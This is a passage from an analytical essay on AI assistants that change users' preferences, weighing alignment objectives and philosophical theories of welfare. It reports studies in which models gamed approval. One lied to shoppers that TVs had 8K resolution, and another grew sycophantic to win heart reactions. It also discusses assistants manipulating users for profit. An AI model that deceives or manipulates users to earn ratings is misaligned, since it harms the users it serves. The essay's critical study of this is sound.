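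| Unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | That of every state of mind she could reach | Leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |

Most of these rules get Bob right. The trouble is that each of them does something odd or useless in another case.

### Holding people to what they first wanted

The initial rule seems to protect Alice, because an assistant that judges everything by her first instruction gains nothing by making her like burgers. However, if she had installed the assistant during a year when she cared only about burgers, it would protect that attitude just as firmly, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Asking users again every few months may not help, since a user whose preferences the system has kept unchanged will probably repeat her original answer.

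Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated lock-in across a whole population. Each simulated person's values shift a little at random, move towards those of neighbours, and adapt to changing circumstances. They also move towards the assistant's record of what the person used to value. Call the strength of that last pull α, the speed at which the assistant updates its record λ, and the speed at which people learn from experience w. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, and we leave out the neighbours and the random shifts, the equations imply that people's values trail behind their circumstances by

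(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, people lag five times as far behind as they would without assistants. If the assistants update eight times as fast, people lag only one and a half times as far behind as they would without them. People in the simulation also use an assistant more when its record matches their values, so a person and her assistant can fall behind together without her losing trust in it. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people change.

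The simulation assumes both a pull towards past values and a set of values that best suits the circumstances. Even if both assumptions are right, faster updating is not obviously good for Alice, because an assistant that quickly accepts each new preference will also accept the ones it produced. A developer who makes the record slow to change protects her from the soothing but may hold her to a diet she no longer needs.

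The initial rule doesn't even guarantee that a system will leave people as they are. Suppose Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This result gets a perfect score of 0 under his original preferences but −5 under his new, anxious ones. His score before the system intervened was −1.

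Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from an example by Derek Parfit, has a similar problem. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets started. His assistant could motivate him, but he would then find that he hates the life. Under the initial rule, the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him at it for as long as the model runs, even though his later self loses 10 points at each step. A friend might well encourage Derek to try poetry, but would presumably let him stop.

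### Waiting for the user's verdict

The final rule is appealing because people often understand an experience better once it is over. It also seems close to common practice, since many developers train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a reply, when the reply may already have influenced them.

Waiting longer before asking for a rating can help. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models to advise shoppers. When the training used ratings from the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose, but the actual value of the purchases fell until shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. One model learned to claim falsely that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When evaluators instead saw a simulation of how each purchase turned out before rating the advice, satisfaction and actual value both rose. The evaluators in training were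 language models, but in a study with human participants, this method also led to better purchases and greater satisfaction.

The shopper in this experiment wanted 8K resolution before, during and after the conversation. Because her preference stayed the same, she could recognize the lie in hindsight. Hindsight would help the soothed Alice much less, because her preference has changed. Under the final rule, an assistant that can change her preferences has an incentive to do so before she gives her verdict. The rule can also produce strange results. Its best plan for Derek is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, presumably so that he is ambitious again when he looks back and is pleased with the poems he hated writing.

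Meta has come closest to testing this kind of objective on a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then rewarded a chatbot for high predictions as well as for helpfulness and safety. They randomly gave each user one of three versions. Hearts became 9.7% more common when the predictions had a small weight in the reward and 28% more common when they had a larger one.

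Both weights lowered the scores for helpfulness and safety, though the smaller weight lowered helpfulness only slightly. The replies became noticeably more cheerful. When the training pushed too hard for hearts, the model repeatedly signed off with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when they end a conversation. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so a small number of reactions shaped how the chatbot talked to everyone. Han and colleagues did not measure whether users' preferences changed. Their trial shows that a company can train a product to win more approval without making it more helpful.

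### What the user would have wanted anyway

The natural-shifts rule is meant to avoid both lock-in and manufactured approval. If Alice would have relaxed about food on her own after recovering, the assistant should follow her more relaxed preferences. If she would have relaxed only because the assistant soothed her, it should act on the worries she would still have had without the soothing.

This fits the ordinary complaint about manipulation well, but it requires the developer to know how Alice would have changed. People's answers vary a good deal even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Some pairs came up repeatedly over three to five sessions, and on average people changed their answers to those pairs between 6% and 20% of the time. They were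 less consistent when the choice was harder.

Some participants seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Others' answers varied more randomly, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but a record of choices doesn't show the cause. If Alice's answers would have varied this much anyway, a small push from her assistant would be very hard to detect.

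It is also hard to say what counts as doing nothing. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a news feed has to put something at the top. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

Even a perfect baseline would not always be a good guide. Derek would stay ambitious if left alone, so the natural-shifts rule also makes him a miserable poet. An assistant that served the baseline of someone drifting into a gambling addiction would help him gamble. The constrained rule, which forbids all influence, would prevent the assistant from making Derek a poet, but it would also prevent a French tutor from getting pupils to enjoy French.

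### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a system to influence a user if, in every state of mind she could reach, she would score its policy at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The system must choose, from the policies that pass this test, one that it could not improve by the standards of any of these states of mind without making it worse by those of another.

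This rule would stop the assistant from soothing Alice, since the Alice who gave the first instruction would object. It would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, because Diana objects when she is tired. It would even let a patient's most fearful self veto every operation if she might become that self, which nobody would accept. As Kanwal and Tran point out, doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so following it will often mean doing nothing.

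A less obvious fault of the rule is that it can permit influence that leaves someone worse off. Whether Charlie aims for two, three or four units of water, he would rather drink two than one. All his possible selves therefore approve of a policy that gets him to drink two by making him anxious. None of them counts the anxiety against the policy, because each judges the drinking by his own target and takes his own level of anxiety as given. Charlie is like Pettigrew's unhappy parent, who approved of adopting a child both before and after it made her life worse. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five examples, the best policy they list under this rule is inaction. In the fifth, it is to make Charlie anxious, and they mark that result as hard to assess.

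This mistake arises partly because people in the model can only score what happens in the world and cannot express preferences about being changed. Real people can say, "I'd like to drink more water, but don't frighten me into it." Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the change from one state of mind to another, which would at least give Charlie a way to object.

### What an ideal self would want

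Perhaps an idealised version of Alice should decide, rather than any actual one. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in the 1980s that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want his actual self to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed version of him would want him to want clear fluids.

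The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for all of humanity in 2004. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had developed further together. Carroll and colleagues treat this as an example of the privileged rule, since it selects one idealised state of mind and judges everything by it.

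Idealising works well for the traveller because he is wrong about a fact. It also has an advantage over asking Alice, since the assistant can change Alice this afternoon without changing what her ideal self would say. But nobody can ask her ideal self, and the philosopher Roderick Firth thought an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. As with Christman's test, the company would probably end up supplying the answer.

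A more serious problem is that Alice could become better informed in many ways. Suppose a system works out her ideal preferences by simulating her as she learns more. If it first has her imagine a heart attack in vivid detail, she may become strict about food. If it first has her imagine forty years of eating salads she doesn't enjoy, she may relax. Both pictures could be accurate, and she could eventually see both. But if the one she sees first affects how she judges the other, whoever chooses the order can determine which preferences the system treats as her ideal ones.

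An AI system can also steer the starting point. Yudkowsky's formula depends partly on the kind of person someone hopes to be, and the soothed Alice hopes to be someone who doesn't fuss about food. A defender of ideal preferences could start from Alice as she was before the influence and accept only conclusions that she would reach by every fair route. This seems right, and it would still rule out lying to the traveller about milk. But on a question like how much pleasure to give up for health, different fair routes may well lead her to different conclusions. The system would then have no ideal preference to act on and should go back to asking her.

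### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that matching preferences is the wrong aim, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences vary with context and over time. They think an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant.

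We already judge human assistants by this standard. If Alice had given her first instruction to a human assistant, a good one would remind her of it when she asked for fast food, find out whether she had really changed her mind, and perhaps suggest waiting until the next day. He would not spend the spring trying to make her care less. We can know this without deciding which Alice has the right priorities. Soothing her would also be wrong, even if she later approved, because a good assistant doesn't use a client's trust to change her without asking.

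Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a research agenda and have not shown that it works. The rules Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models are partly standards of this kind, but the companies wrote them without anything like an agreement among everyone affected. Roles can also conflict. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient while doctors focus more on diagnosis and treatment, so averaging their views could give a hospital's AI system confused guidance.

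AI could also change what people think a good assistant is. After ten years of soothing assistants, most users might say that a good one keeps them calm. Li describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues (2025) that may help. They distinguish thin values, which come with little or no justification, from thick ones, which come with an account of why they deserve to be norms. Thin values may result from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. "Users like to be soothed" would be a thin value. "An assistant should keep its agreements, because otherwise nobody could make plans with it" is thicker, and people who have never used the product can assess the claim.

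Somebody still has to judge whether the justification is good, and a company could influence that judgement too. But it would have to persuade doctors, regulators, rival companies and people without assistants, which is much harder than persuading one user. Standards for roles therefore seem harder to corrupt than a user's approval.

### Limits on how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran think AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences, so developers should govern how those preferences develop. They would let a system improve its best estimate of a person's well-being, within five limits.

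- It must not create too much conflict between her urges, goals, commitments and values.
- Looking back at the end, she must not regret too much of what happened.
- It must not move her preferences too far or too fast from a baseline.
- It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

In the case of the soothed Alice, only the limit on movement plainly counts against what the assistant did, and how strongly depends on where the developer sets it. Soothing her reduced the conflict between her appetite and her concern for her health. She looks back on it without regret, and the assistant told her nothing false. Keeping her options open might have protected her if the assistant had been unsure what she wanted, but her first instruction was clear.

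Kanwal and Tran define that limit as a maximum shift at any one step and a total budget for the whole period. They calculate how much of the budget a system has used by measuring how far a person's expected preferences are from the baseline at each step and adding up the distances. A small permanent change can therefore use more of the budget than a large temporary one. If a complete reversal counts as 1 and the system measures daily, a shift of 0.1 that lasts a year uses 36.5 units, while a complete reversal that lasts a week uses 7. This makes some sense, because lasting changes matter more. But a good teacher who gives pupils a lifelong love of books would also use up almost any budget.

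They partly solve this by letting the baseline vary. For a tutoring system, the baseline could be how pupils would develop with a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, and that respecting her agency may then require changing that path.

Comparing expected preferences can also miss an assistant's influence. If the assistant is equally likely to make someone much more or much less anxious than she would have been, the two possibilities can cancel out. Carroll and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of all the ways her state of mind might develop.

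Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point and leave the size of the budget open. Perhaps the user should set it. Omar, who asked his assistant to make him want to exercise, could allow a large change in his attitude to running and almost none in anything else. Users who haven't set a budget could get a small one by default. If Omar later asked for a bigger one, the assistant could first pause its encouragement, as in his six-week review.

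## Welfare when desires can be created

A developer could aim to make Alice's life go as well as possible instead of choosing among her preferences. On a desire theory of welfare, that means getting her what she wants, which the developer could do by giving her desires that are easy to satisfy. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether this would do a person any good.

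Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. From then on, she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but leaving the desire unsatisfied for more than an hour would be very painful. Parfit promises her as much of the drug as she needs, so she can satisfy the desire at once and spend the rest of each day as she does now.

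She would rather not be an addict, and she will always regret becoming one. But these desires are mild, because the addiction causes her little trouble beyond carrying supplies around. If we measure welfare by adding up satisfied desires and subtracting unsatisfied ones, each weighted by its strength, thousands of intense morning desires easily outweigh her regret, and Parfit has made her better off. He finds this conclusion implausible, as most people would. An AI system that adds up its user's satisfaction at each step makes the same calculation, which is why Bob was converted under the real-time rule.

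If we repaired a desire theory of welfare by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, the theory would imply that agony isn't bad for the person experiencing it. Someone in agony strongly wants to be out of that state, but she would prefer not to have that desire, because on Parfit's account a sensation she didn't mind would not be painful.

### Preferences over whole lives

Parfit thinks it more plausible to count only "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The woman would prefer a life without the addiction whether or not he injects her, so the drug makes her life worse. Her morning desires don't count separately, because she already considered them when she compared the two lives. Parfit also imagines choosing between fifty wonderful years and an endless life that is barely worth living but contains a few small pleasures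 each day. Adding up satisfactions favours the endless life, while a global preference would probably favour the fifty years.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, points out a difficulty with global preferences. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto herself to save five strangers. Overall, she prefers the outcome in which she dies, yet dying is hardly best for her. Heathwood would rather keep adding up desires but count only those that involve genuine attraction, not just a disposition to pursue something. In an example he takes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though nothing about radios appeals to him. That urge would not count. Heathwood believes this restriction deals with both the trolley case and Parfit's drug.

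The restriction would help with some AI systems. If a user feels compelled to open a companion app that no longer appeals to her, opening it does her no good on Heathwood's theory. But the soothed Alice is genuinely attracted to burgers. Heathwood explicitly counts desires that are not autonomous, so his theory counts hers even though the assistant gave it to her.

He is so inclusive because we often benefit people by giving them new desires. Introducing a friend to a dish or a hobby that she comes to love seems kind. A theory that ignored created desires would have to explain why it isn't.

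Heathwood also describes a harder case in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. A billionaire offers a woman a new life with a city, friends and a career that don't appeal to her. If she accepts, she can never see her family again. A "complacency pill" will gradually make her want all of this and stop missing her old life, which was fine but had some disappointments. Heathwood says the case might lead someone to judge every possible life by the woman's current desires, but he judges each life by the desires she would have while living it.

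### Created desires that add nothing

The philosopher Christoph Fehige denies that satisfying a new desire is a gain. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) quotes his example, in which someone paints the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Fehige doubts that anyone has done Kate a favour. On his view, called antifrustrationism, an unsatisfied desire is bad for a person, and satisfying it only removes that harm. Peter Singer once compared this to a ledger in which each new desire is a debt and satisfying it cancels the debt.

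Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, sets out four formulas for calculating welfare from desires. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice already has an unmet desire to eat healthily, worth 5. An assistant could create 50 small desires for different takeaway meals, worth 1 each, and satisfy them all. It could instead get her the healthy food, or soothe her until she no longer wants it.

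| What the assistant does | Satisfied desires | Satisfied share of all desires | Satisfied minus unsatisfied | Minus unsatisfied only (Fehige) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Creates and satisfies 50 small desires | 50 | 0.91 | 45 | −5 |
| Meets her earlier desire | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Removes her earlier desire | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting unsatisfied desires from satisfied ones gives Alice a score of 45 with the takeaways and only 5 with the food she asked for. On Fehige's view, she scores −5 with the takeaways, the same as she would have without them. Fehige's view seems to describe much better what the assistant has done for her.

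But Fehige's formula gives a score of 0 both for meeting Alice's desire and for removing it, so it gives no reason to object to the soothing. Hemmerich illustrates this with Beth, a prisoner who longs to be free but would be just as frustrated in other ways outside. She could probably escape through a tunnel, or she could take a pill that would certainly end her longing. Fehige's view seems to imply that she should take the pill, because only the pill is certain to work.

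Fehige's view also implies that no one could make Anna better off. Depression has left her with no desire except to lie in bed all day, and she gets to do that, so she has no frustrated desires. Yet a good therapist would try to get her interested in things again. As Dietz notes, Fehige also accepts that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for a person than never having existed. This is a serious drawback, even though the view protects against unwanted desires.

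Alice's preferences over whole lives give a clearer answer. If she would prefer the life with healthy food to the life with takeaways, whichever one she was living, then the assistant has harmed her, no matter how many meals it brings her.

Now suppose the assistant can change that preference as well. Parfit's addict went on regretting the drug, so her global preferences stayed the same. But the soothed Alice prefers the life of takeaways, which conflicts with her earlier preference. Parfit discusses a milder conflict of this kind, in which he could stay at home with *King Lear* or go to a party, and would be glad of his choice either way. He suggests that if he would be very glad of the play but only mildly glad of the party, the play gives him the better evening. By that reasoning, an assistant could make the life of takeaways better for Alice just by making her gladder of it than she would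 have been of a healthy life.

### Lives that disagree about which is better

Bykvist (2007) shows in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that the difficulty goes beyond manipulation. Two principles look reasonable. One is that a life is good for a person if she has a positive attitude to it while living it. The other is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she was living. Suppose her attitudes are as follows, where a positive number means she is in favour of a life.

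| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she is living A | 0 | −2 |
| If she is living B | 8 | 6 |

She prefers A in both cases, so the second principle makes A the better life. But if she lived A, she would be indifferent to it, and if she lived B, she would be in favour of it. By the first principle, B is good for her and A isn't, so A can't be better.

Bykvist gives up the second principle. He holds that how she would feel about one life while living the other is irrelevant to how good that life would be for her. He therefore compares how she would feel about A while living A (0) with how she would feel about B while living B (6), and concludes that B is better for her.

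This method handles Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent well. She would value a childless life at 120 while living it and parenthood at 12, so staying childless is better for her. The answer is also stable, because the better life is the same whichever one she lives. But the method doesn't protect people from a system that can change how they will feel. If Alice would value her healthy life at 12 while living it, the assistant can make the takeaways better for her by getting her to value them at 13.

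Bykvist could exclude that result, since he assumes that preferences that are irrational or not a person's own have already been removed. His standard of welfare would then depend on a test of autonomy and share that test's problems. He also says that his theory doesn't deal with newly created desires or with conflicts between a person's earlier and later desires.

Some desires are conditional on lasting. A man may want to marry only if he will still want to be married afterwards. Ideals can be unconditional, as when Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in future even if he stops caring about it. If Alice's desire was also unconditional, the soothing did not cancel it. She has an unmet past desire, and desire theorists disagree about whether past desires count towards welfare.

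Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, suggests giving weight to how long a person has a desire and how strong it is on average. This would stop an assistant from raising Alice's welfare with a series of brief cravings. It would be less useful against an assistant she has used for ten years, because by then the desires it gave her could be among her oldest.

### Whether the change itself benefits her

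Dietz starts from the political theorist Brian Barry's suggestion that some desire theorists might say they are "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". This position would let a desire theorist object to the soothing, and the philosopher Connie Rosati gives a reason to hold it. Rosati argues that what is good for someone should suit her, and that the things she comes to care about through hypnosis or indoctrination don't suit her, because "she has been made to fit them".

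The slogan is hard to turn into a theory. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. The hypnosis may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, getting it seems to benefit her. A friend who couldn't have prevented the hypnosis would have a reason to buy her a copy, so the created desire has to count toward her welfare.

Dietz considers the possibility that a created desire counts for some people and not for others. The hypnotist cannot count the desire when deciding whether to create it, because its existence depends on his decision, but the friend can. In Alice's case, the company could not treat her future enjoyment as a reason to soothe her, while anyone cooking for her next year could take it into account. This rule is attractive as a guide to action but odd as a theory of welfare, because how well someone's life goes would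 depend on who was assessing it. Alice does not control the soothing, so she would also have to regard the created desires as a benefit, even though the company may not count them.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey would keep the rule but apply it only to reasons for action. He imagines an athlete who dreams of Olympic success and will achieve some of it. A pill would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would manage easily. Dorsey accepts that the pill would raise the athlete's welfare but denies that the athlete has a self-interested reason to take it. Dietz finds this hard to believe, because if settling for shuffleboard would be a terrible tragedy, as Dorsey says, surely it would make the athlete worse off.

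Yu's *Hidden Desires* (2022) describes a related problem. Desire theories seem to imply that, as far as self-interest goes, people should be neutral between satisfying a desire and replacing it with an equally strong one that they also satisfy, but most people aren't. A desire theorist could reply that people also have an unspoken desire to keep their current desires. But an AI system could outweigh that desire by making the replacement strong enough.

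Dietz concludes that a desire theorist may have to accept that creating satisfied desires benefits people, and object on other grounds. We also have reasons to respect Alice's autonomy, though he adds that a large enough benefit could outweigh them. Like Pettigrew's weighted scores, this view offers little protection against a company that can make the benefit as large as it likes.

### Pleasure and the experience machine

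On a simple hedonist theory, wanting new things does not in itself make Alice better off. The addict's injections do her no good, however much she wants them, because they give her no pleasure. A hedonist can therefore reach the right answer about Parfit's drug without considering where the addict's desires came from.

Pleasure can be produced directly, however. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and not just feel that they have done them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

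Some philosophers suspect that people refuse to enter the experience machine partly because they prefer what they are used to. In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. This weakens the case against hedonism, since far fewer people would presumably stay if contact with reality mattered most to them. But it doesn't make pleasure a safe target for an AI system. If only pleasure counts, the ideal companion app is one whose users never want to leave, as long as they keep enjoying themselves and don't suffer for it later.

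Pleasure may also depend on desire. Satisfying a thirst and reading a tragedy don't feel alike, and Parfit doubts that all pleasures share any distinctive feeling. He suggests that pleasures are experiences people want while having them. Some drugs reportedly leave a sensation unchanged but stop the patient from minding it, and we would still call them painkillers. If Parfit is right, an assistant that changes which experiences Alice wants also changes which ones are pleasant for her.

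### Objective goods and capabilities

Parfit lists things that might be good for people whether or not they want them, including knowledge, developing one's abilities, and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived and being manipulated. On a list like his, soothing Alice could harm her both by damaging her health and by manipulating her, and the assistant can't remove either harm by changing how she feels.

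The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a related approach based on capabilities, which are the things a person is really able to do or be. Someone who fasts for religious reasons and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished. Nussbaum's ten central capabilities include bodily health, play, affiliation (such as friendship), and practical reason, which means being able to form a view of what is good and plan one's life by it. An assistant that left Alice unable to question her calm would damage her capability for practical reason, even if she always ate well.

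Creating desires or engineering pleasure is not enough to meet such standards, but somebody must choose what goes on the list. Nussbaum offers hers as one that people with different religions and philosophies could endorse for political purposes, and she leaves it open to revision. Sen has declined to set a permanent list and thinks people should decide through public discussion which capabilities matter in each setting. A developer that chose the list for a widely used assistant would be deciding how millions of people's lives should go.

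Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* proposes two requirements for a public standard of welfare. Each person should, as far as is reasonable, be able to recognise the standard as covering what she wants for herself and giving those things roughly the importance she does. The standard should also allow for reasonable disagreement. These requirements would prevent a company from simply imposing its own list, but the first would make the standard depend on people's desires again. After ten years of soothing, people might not recognise a standard that gave much weight to vigilance about their health.

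The best list for judging an AI system would probably be short and limited to things almost everyone needs, such as enough food and sleep, some friends, and the ability to find out what is happening to them. Such a list can be used to identify serious harm without settling whether opera is better than football. By this standard, the assistant that ruined Alice's health harmed her, but there is little basis for judging one that made her love jazz.

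### Adaptive preferences

People argued about created desires well before AI could create any, because poverty and oppression can also change what people want. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes his mind about a fact, but Elster was interested in the wider tendency to stop wanting what one cannot have. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, a desire theorist has to say that keeping them from him does him no harm. Elster thought this showed that satisfying people's wants is a poor test of whether a society is just.

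Elster distinguished this adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. The fox's change happens without his noticing and merely relieves his frustration. Elster also suggested a partial safeguard, which is that if someone could have done otherwise, a lack of options can't explain her preference.

Sen applied the idea to severe deprivation. People who have lived for years with hunger or domination may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wishing for what seems impossible, so surveys of their satisfaction understate how badly off they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half of the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were generally more deprived, so they are unlikely to have been so much healthier. Nussbaum described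 malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them they were entitled to better.

Both examples may involve beliefs as well as preferences. A woman who has never been well may not know what good health feels like, and someone who thinks clean water is impossible may want it very much without complaining. Sen's objection applies whether the cause is a belief or a preference, because reported satisfaction is a bad measure of welfare in both cases.

 

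In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader tries to question some of deprived people's preferences without discounting all of them. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and if she would probably give it up after thinking it over in better conditions. The test applies to particular preferences, so it does not treat the whole person as incapable of choosing. Khader also warns that what looks like adaptation may be a sensible bargain. For example, a woman who eats last may be keeping the goodwill of relatives she depends on.

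Dorsey argued in 2017 that if something is wrong with a deprived person's adaptive preference, the adaptation doesn't explain it. Limited options shape nearly everyone's preferences, and someone who took up teaching because she couldn't be an astronaut may love teaching as much as anyone loves anything.

Elizabeth Barnes raised a different doubt in 2009. Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. Barnes argued that this dismissal assumes disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. People do not generally dismiss a woman's contentment with being a woman in this way, although sexism limits her options too. Khader's test raises the same question, because someone has to decide what basic flourishing includes.

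### An AI that fits desires to what it can supply

Suppose a lonely man wants friends who will visit him. A companion app offers him conversation at any hour but no visitors, and after a year he prefers the app. As with the fox, his desires have moved towards what he can get.

The two cases differ in other ways. Nobody arranged for the fox to lose interest in grapes, and nobody profited from it. The app's owner does profit, and so is closer to Galbraith's man who bred his own demons. The fox also came to think less of what he couldn't reach, whereas the app may make its own conversation more appealing. And the man using the app may have had a good option nearby, such as a club he would have enjoyed.

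Elster's safeguard fails because of this last difference. Alice could have ordered a salad every night, so a lack of options doesn't explain her love of burgers. But Elster's test rules out only that cause, so it no longer shows that she formed the preference freely.

Khader's test does better. Alice's new preference threatens her health, she formed it under an influence that served someone else, and she might well drop it after a few months without the assistant. The lonely man's preference less clearly conflicts with his basic flourishing, especially if the app is one of several things he enjoys. Dorsey's argument also applies here. The man's desires aren't bad for him just because the app shaped them. To object, we would have to point to something else, such as the friends he no longer tries to make or the app owner's lack of permission to change him.

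One practical check for adaptation would be to restore the missing option. If someone offered the fox a ladder and he ate the grapes, we would know that he had wanted them after all. Likewise, an investigator could arrange for a neighbour to visit the lonely man every week and see whether he still preferred the app. If he did, the app might have changed him deeply, or he might never have much liked visitors, so the check can reveal some adaptation but can't rule it out.

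### Paternalism

If Alice's welfare doesn't depend on what she wants, someone else may claim to know better than she does what is good for her, which is the usual objection to objective standards of welfare. A company with a list of what is good for people could deny her burgers, hide them or make her ashamed of them for her own sake.

The usual reply separates what is good for a person from what others may do to her. A doctor can be sure that an operation would benefit a patient and still have no right to perform it without her consent. Nussbaum therefore asks governments to secure capabilities but leave adults free not to use them, for example by making sure that people can eat well while letting them fast if they choose.

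Hausman (2022) defends a modest paternalism in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. He describes a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. He doubts that people have a hidden, consistent set of preferences, though economists might say that her true preference was to abstain. Instead of trying to identify true preferences, policymakers can rely on rules of thumb, such as that most people do better if they save for retirement and eat healthier food. Employers can therefore enrol staff in a pension by default, and cafeterias can display salads prominently. Such policies will be wrong for some people, but they do little harm because anyone can ignore them.

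His defence works because the nudges are weak. It wouldn't support an assistant that could make people want salads, because someone for whom the rule was wrong would no longer want to ignore it.

Welfare standards in general may justify changing people to fit them. Suppose, as some philosophers think, that a life goes well when a person has objectively good things and also wants them. An AI assistant could then improve Alice's life either by giving her good things she already wants or by making her want whatever good things are available. If knowledge is one of these goods and Alice prefers football to chemistry, the assistant could make her prefer chemistry.

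*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, illustrates this worry with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. In the example, Arneson is happily married, loves his friends and enjoys philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of this and spend his days contentedly reading science, and he would feel better about his life by every measure. John Rawls complained that theories which favour such changes treat people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for greater satisfaction. The essay concludes that taking the pill would be worse for Arneson if he doesn't want it.

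A defender of welfare could reply that the pill would be good for Arneson but that nobody may force it on him. The essay questions the purpose of such a rule if breaking it would truly benefit him. One answer is that people have a claim to run their own lives, even badly, which is why patients may refuse treatment. Another reply the essay considers is that his two sets of attitudes are too different to compare. But if they can't be compared, his welfare would give us no reason to stop someone from slipping him the pill.

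The essay proposes that new attitudes should never make up for frustrating the ones a person already has or would have had anyway. This protects Arneson and Alice. It does much less for Anna, whose only desire is to stay in bed, because a new interest in the world could not count in favour of treating her. The essay mentions a compromise that counts new attitudes but requires a large gain before they can outweigh old ones, and rejects it because it still imposes too much on people. The compromise would also fail to constrain a system that could produce gains of any size.

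Treatment would restore Anna's ability to care about things, while the pill would destroy attachments that Arneson already has and wants to keep. A standard that gives special weight to a person's capacity to form and pursue aims can therefore favour helping her and leaving him alone. This standard is paternalistic towards Anna if she refuses help, but most people already accept some paternalism towards the severely depressed.

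### Judging by opportunities

Robert Sugden, who doubted that people's preferences stay the same in every context, argues in a working paper on contractarian ethics that someone's considered preferences can't identify what she values when those preferences are unstable or incoherent. He proposes using people's considered judgements about opportunity as the standard instead. A person who doesn't know what she will want tomorrow can still value being able to get it.

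In later work, Sugden defended markets on this basis. He described a responsible person as someone who treats all her choices as her own, including those she no longer agrees with. If she orders a burger on Monday and regrets it on Tuesday, she had the opportunity to order something else, and nobody needs to decide which day's preference was the true one. This view avoids much of the trouble with Alice. It also leaves little room for paternalism, since nobody has to judge what is good for the person choosing.

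The standard can detect some of what an AI system might do. If Alice finds all her meals through the assistant and it stops listing salads, she has lost an opportunity, even if she never notices. But the soothing removes none of her options, so the standard doesn't detect it. If a company could make sure that Alice never wanted a salad, it could offer her many salads without risking its burger sales.

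Sugden could answer that Alice is still responsible for what she orders. That seems fair when her tastes vary with her mood or the weather, but less fair when the company steers them for its own benefit, because she then bears the consequences of choices that the company did much to produce.

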